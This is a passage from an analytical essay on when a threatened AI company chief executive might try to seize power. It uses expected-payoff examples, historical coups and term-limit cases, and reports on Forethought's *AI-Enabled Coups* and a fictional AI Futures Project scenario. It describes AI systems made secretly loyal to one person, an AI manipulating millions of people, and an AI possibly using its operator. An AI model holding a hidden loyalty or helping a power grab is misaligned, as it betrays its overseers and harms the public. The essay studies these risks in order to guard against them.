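| Challenger | 20% | 20 | 30 | Hold back |
| Laggard | 2% | 2 | 10 | Hold back |
| Front-runner about to be overtaken or removed | 30% | 30 | 10 | Attempt |

Leaders who are desperate enough to try to seize power are usually less able to do it, because whatever puts a company behind, such as weaker AI or less money, also reduces its leader's chance of success. The leader of a company that is far behind is as desperate as the leader of a threatened front-runner, but has almost no chance of succeeding. The leader of a secure front-runner has the means but too much to lose.

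They coincide when someone still has the means but expects to lose them soon. A rival may be about to overtake the company, its board may be about to dismiss the chief executive, or the government may be about to take over the project. In each case, waiting would reduce the leader's chance of success from 30% towards the laggard's 2%.

A leader in this position may still have lawful ways to fight back. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within days. A leader who can win that way has a higher payoff from holding back than the 10 in the table.

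### Scruples, prison and the value of more power

The example leaves out moral scruples, which would lower the value of even a successful power grab. If guilt lowered that value by more than 20 for the threatened front-runner, he would hold back. Many people would refuse to seize power whatever their odds of success.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that scruples are only partly reassuring, because people tend not to think seriously about seizing power when they have no chance of doing it. Their lack of interest today is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if they had the opportunity. He also expects any attempt to develop gradually. Someone might keep seeking influence for reasons that seem good, and consider taking control only once they already have most of it.

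Small steps can also hide the total risk. Ten steps that each carry a 5% chance of exposure together carry about a 40% chance, but the person never has to decide whether to accept 40%. The rogue traders also began their deceptions with much smaller positions than the ones that ruined them. But a gradual attempt gives colleagues more chances to notice and the person more chances to stop.

**Fear of prison** makes failure worse than 0. The threatened front-runner would hold back if he valued failure at less than about −29, because a 70% chance of failure would then cancel his expected gain. A long prison sentence could easily be that bad for someone who could otherwise retire rich. It would matter less to someone who already expected prison for earlier crimes, but most AI company leaders have no obvious reason to expect that.

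Extra power may also be worth less to people who already have a lot of it. This is a good reason to expect restraint from a secure front-runner, who would attempt a power grab only if success were worth more than 267, over three times what he has. But it is a weak reason to expect restraint from the threatened front-runner, who would attempt one if success were worth anything above 33.

Finally, a leader may believe that **a rival's victory would be worse for the world**. OpenAI's founders had this worry early on. In an email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of rival DeepMind. But Sutskever also wanted to limit his own side's power. According to AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, he went on to warn against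 creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

Someone else might draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose a leader is sure that a rival will win unless he seizes power, and he values the harm from the rival's win at 60. Only a successful attempt avoids that harm, so success is now worth 160 more than failure instead of 100. The challenger's 20% chance is then worth 32, slightly more than the 30 he gives up by trying, so he tries to seize power. The laggard would do the same only if he valued the harm at more than 400.

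A leader's belief about a rival can therefore lead him to try to seize power even if he isn't personally desperate, at least if he has a reasonable chance of success. But a leader who cares about the world should also count the harm that his own illegitimate rule might do, and people are poor judges of that. He should also consider other ways to stop the rival, such as warning the government.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to gain control, some may try to seize it first. Its main reason for optimism is that most powerful people would lose if someone else took over, so they have an interest in preventing any power grab.

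### Presidents who have to leave office

No AI company leader is known to have tried to take over a country, but many national leaders have tried to keep power illegitimately. Presidents who reach a term limit are the closest parallel to the threatened front-runner, because they still control the government and know when they will lose it.

*The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010) studied presidents in office between 1960 and 2005. It argues that, among presidents who face similar constraints, whether they decide to overstay depends on what they would lose by leaving. Office is worth more in countries with widespread corruption and a large public sector, and leaving is more dangerous for a president who might lose his assets or his immunity from prosecution.

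This supports the idea that what happens to leaders after they lose matters. It does not show that facing removal makes leaders more likely to attempt a power grab, because that would require comparing them with leaders whose positions were secure. Corruption can also have more than one effect, since a corrupt president may have more to fear from prosecutors and more officials who depend on him.

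If the argument is right, leaders should be more willing to give up power when retirement is more attractive. In 2007 Joaquim Chissano, a former president of Mozambique, won an award worth about £2.5 million from a foundation that rewards African leaders who govern well and leave office on time. The money is unlikely to tempt a president who has stolen billions, but it might influence one who is undecided about leaving.

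Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) found in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that only about a third of the presidents who tried to stay past their term limits failed. Popular resistance stopped most of those, while courts were mostly ineffective. With a two-thirds chance of success, the attempt in the example would have a higher expected payoff than leaving for anyone whose payoff from leaving was below 67. But many of these presidents used methods that looked legal, such as writing a new constitution and claiming that it reset the limit. An AI company's leader has no office whose term he could extend in this way.

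A **self-coup** is a closer match, because it is openly illegal. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) defines it as a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting national leader, and counts 147 between 1950 and 2022, about two a year worldwide. According to an Asia Times article about the South Korean president's failed attempt in December 2024, self-coups are rare in long-established democracies, and leaders whose self-coups fail seldom stay in office for long. This fits the second premise of the reassuring argument.

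One disputed case fits it less well. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze argue that the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 was an attempted self-coup by President Donald Trump, who had lost the election and had two weeks left in office. They find that self-coups succeed or fail depending on whether the armed forces support them, and Trump did not have that support. If they are right, he tried to stay in power despite having little chance of success. He also won the presidency again in 2024, so failure does not always destroy a leader's standing or drive away his allies.

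Ordinary coups, in which soldiers or other insiders overthrow a leader, are better evidence about the means of seizing power than about the motive. According to Timoneda, about half of all attempts since 1946 have failed, and nearly three quarters took place in dictatorships. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that coups are rare but often succeed because plotters act only when their chances look good. If so, someone who tried without waiting for a good opportunity would fail much more than half the time, and a lack of means probably stops many people who have a motive.

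### Could AI replace human supporters?

Desperate leaders are usually weak, partly because they have lost support. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers in a coup want to join the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince them that the outcome is already settled. A leader whom everyone expects to lose will find this difficult.

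AI could weaken this restraint, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems and robots could do these jobs, a small group might seize power with few human supporters or none. The report identifies three dangers:

- A government or army might use AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
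- AI systems might be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone.
- A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's.

Human allies may leave a chief executive who seems to be losing, but AI systems that follow his orders would not. He could remain dangerous until he lost control of those systems. In the example, his payoff from holding back could fall to 10 while his chance of success stayed at 30%.

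The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. When the report appeared in April 2025, AI was far from this capable. AI has improved quickly since then, but armies still depend on human soldiers. The first two dangers also require governments or armies to hand important work to AI.

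Filan objects that arms manufacturers have never used their own weapons to take over a country that buys from them. Davidson knows of no such case either. He explains that the manufacturers would need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and that countries buy from several competing suppliers. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles if robots replaced soldiers and one company's AI designed most of the weapons.

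Another objection is that other people would have powerful AI too, and could use it to defend themselves. This is convincing while several companies are within a few months of each other, as they were in late 2026, but would be less so if one company's AI began to improve itself and pulled far ahead. Davidson adds that politicians might get good advice from AI and ignore it.

Davidson also thinks a company would face obstacles that a head of state would not. A president could openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, but a company would have to keep its plan secret, perhaps for years, while outsiders developed better ways to test its systems. Armies also use many different systems and already look for foreign tampering. The report's argument is therefore stronger for presidents than for chief executives.

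There are a few partial precedents for power grabs by private companies. Davidson mentions the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country. Filan suggests Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Russian mercenary company Wagner and sent its fighters towards Moscow in June 2023. The defence ministry had ordered them to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended his independence. He gave up within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove Russia's military commanders rather than its government, but his case shows that a threatened leader with the means to act may do so even when his chances are poor.

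### A chief executive who fears losing control

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a similar motive in its fictional scenario. The chief executive of the leading AI company expects the government to realise how powerful his AI has become and then nationalise the company, regulate it heavily or misuse its technology. He wants a good future for humanity but also likes being in charge. As calls for oversight grow, he feels his chance to act is disappearing, so he secretly makes the company's AI loyal to himself. He plans to decide later whether to use that loyalty.

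His fear turns out to be correct, because the government soon gives control of the company to a committee. By then the AI is already working for him, and over the next few years it helps him become the real ruler behind a weak president.

This chief executive is winning the race against other companies, so his competitive position alone would not make him desperate. But he expects to lose control of his own company. The scenario is therefore closer to the last row of the table than to a failing firm. It also shows why a first step can be tempting, since he can tell himself that he is only keeping his options open.

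The story assumes, as AI Futures Project openly states, that developers can give AI the goals they want but nobody can reliably check what goals it has. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive is hungry for power. Readers can judge for themselves how likely it is that the chief executive would be so power-hungry. If the company's lead were smaller, rivals and the government would find it easier to resist him.

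A sceptic might also doubt that an AI could quietly make an unelected businessman the most powerful person in a country. Other ambitious people would compete for the same influence, and manipulation strong enough to defeat them might be obvious. The best reply is that a very capable AI could advise and persuade millions of people at once, which no political campaign has ever done. No one knows how much this would achieve.

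Unlike ordinary plotters, the chief executive also has to rely on an AI, and if he cannot check its goals, he cannot tell whether it is loyal to him or only using him. Filan argues that even a 5% chance that it is using him should deter someone with a comfortable life. If the threatened front-runner values that outcome at −500, a 5% chance of it lowers his average payoff from an attempt from 30 to 3.5, which is less than the 10 he gets by holding back.

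Davidson replies that a company might already be taking the same risk by releasing the AI normally. If so, not attempting to seize power would be worth −15.5, and the attempt would again look better. But he concedes that a plotter would probably want to spread the AI faster than normal, which adds to the danger. So fear of disloyal AI deters only leaders who take that risk seriously in their ordinary work.

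Estimates of the overall probability of a power grab are guesses. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI does not take over. Davidson thinks a tiny group will probably not seize control of the United States, because power is widely shared today and almost everyone has a reason to keep it that way, but he would not put the chance below 1%. These figures are not specific to leaders who expect to lose. They also cover power grabs by people who were secure and wanted more power.

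### The likelier gamble

For a leader who is falling behind, **reckless deployment** is an easier option than seizing power. It means releasing a powerful AI system, or relying on it inside the company, before anyone has tested it properly. This may be legal, it requires no conspiracy, and colleagues may see it as ordinary commercial urgency.

The laggard in the example would refuse a power grab with a 2% chance of success. But suppose rushing out a new model gives him a 15% chance of catching up, which is worth 80 to him, and leaves him with 5 if he fails. His average payoff is then 0.15 × 80 + 0.85 × 5, or about 16, which is more than the 10 he gets by being careful. This calculation leaves out any harm the model might do to other people.

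The reassuring argument is weak here because its second premise no longer holds. A leader whose rushed release fails to win customers may lose some money and prestige, but is unlikely to lose everything. Many rushed releases will also do no serious harm, which makes the next one easier to justify.

*Extreme power concentration* argues that the prospect of one group gaining lasting control could make powerful people more willing to take risky bets to avoid losing out. Fear of a rival's power grab could therefore lead a company to take dangerous shortcuts even if nobody there would try to seize power. Its leader might see these shortcuts as a way to protect democracy, so the scruples that would stop him from seizing power could make him more willing to rush.
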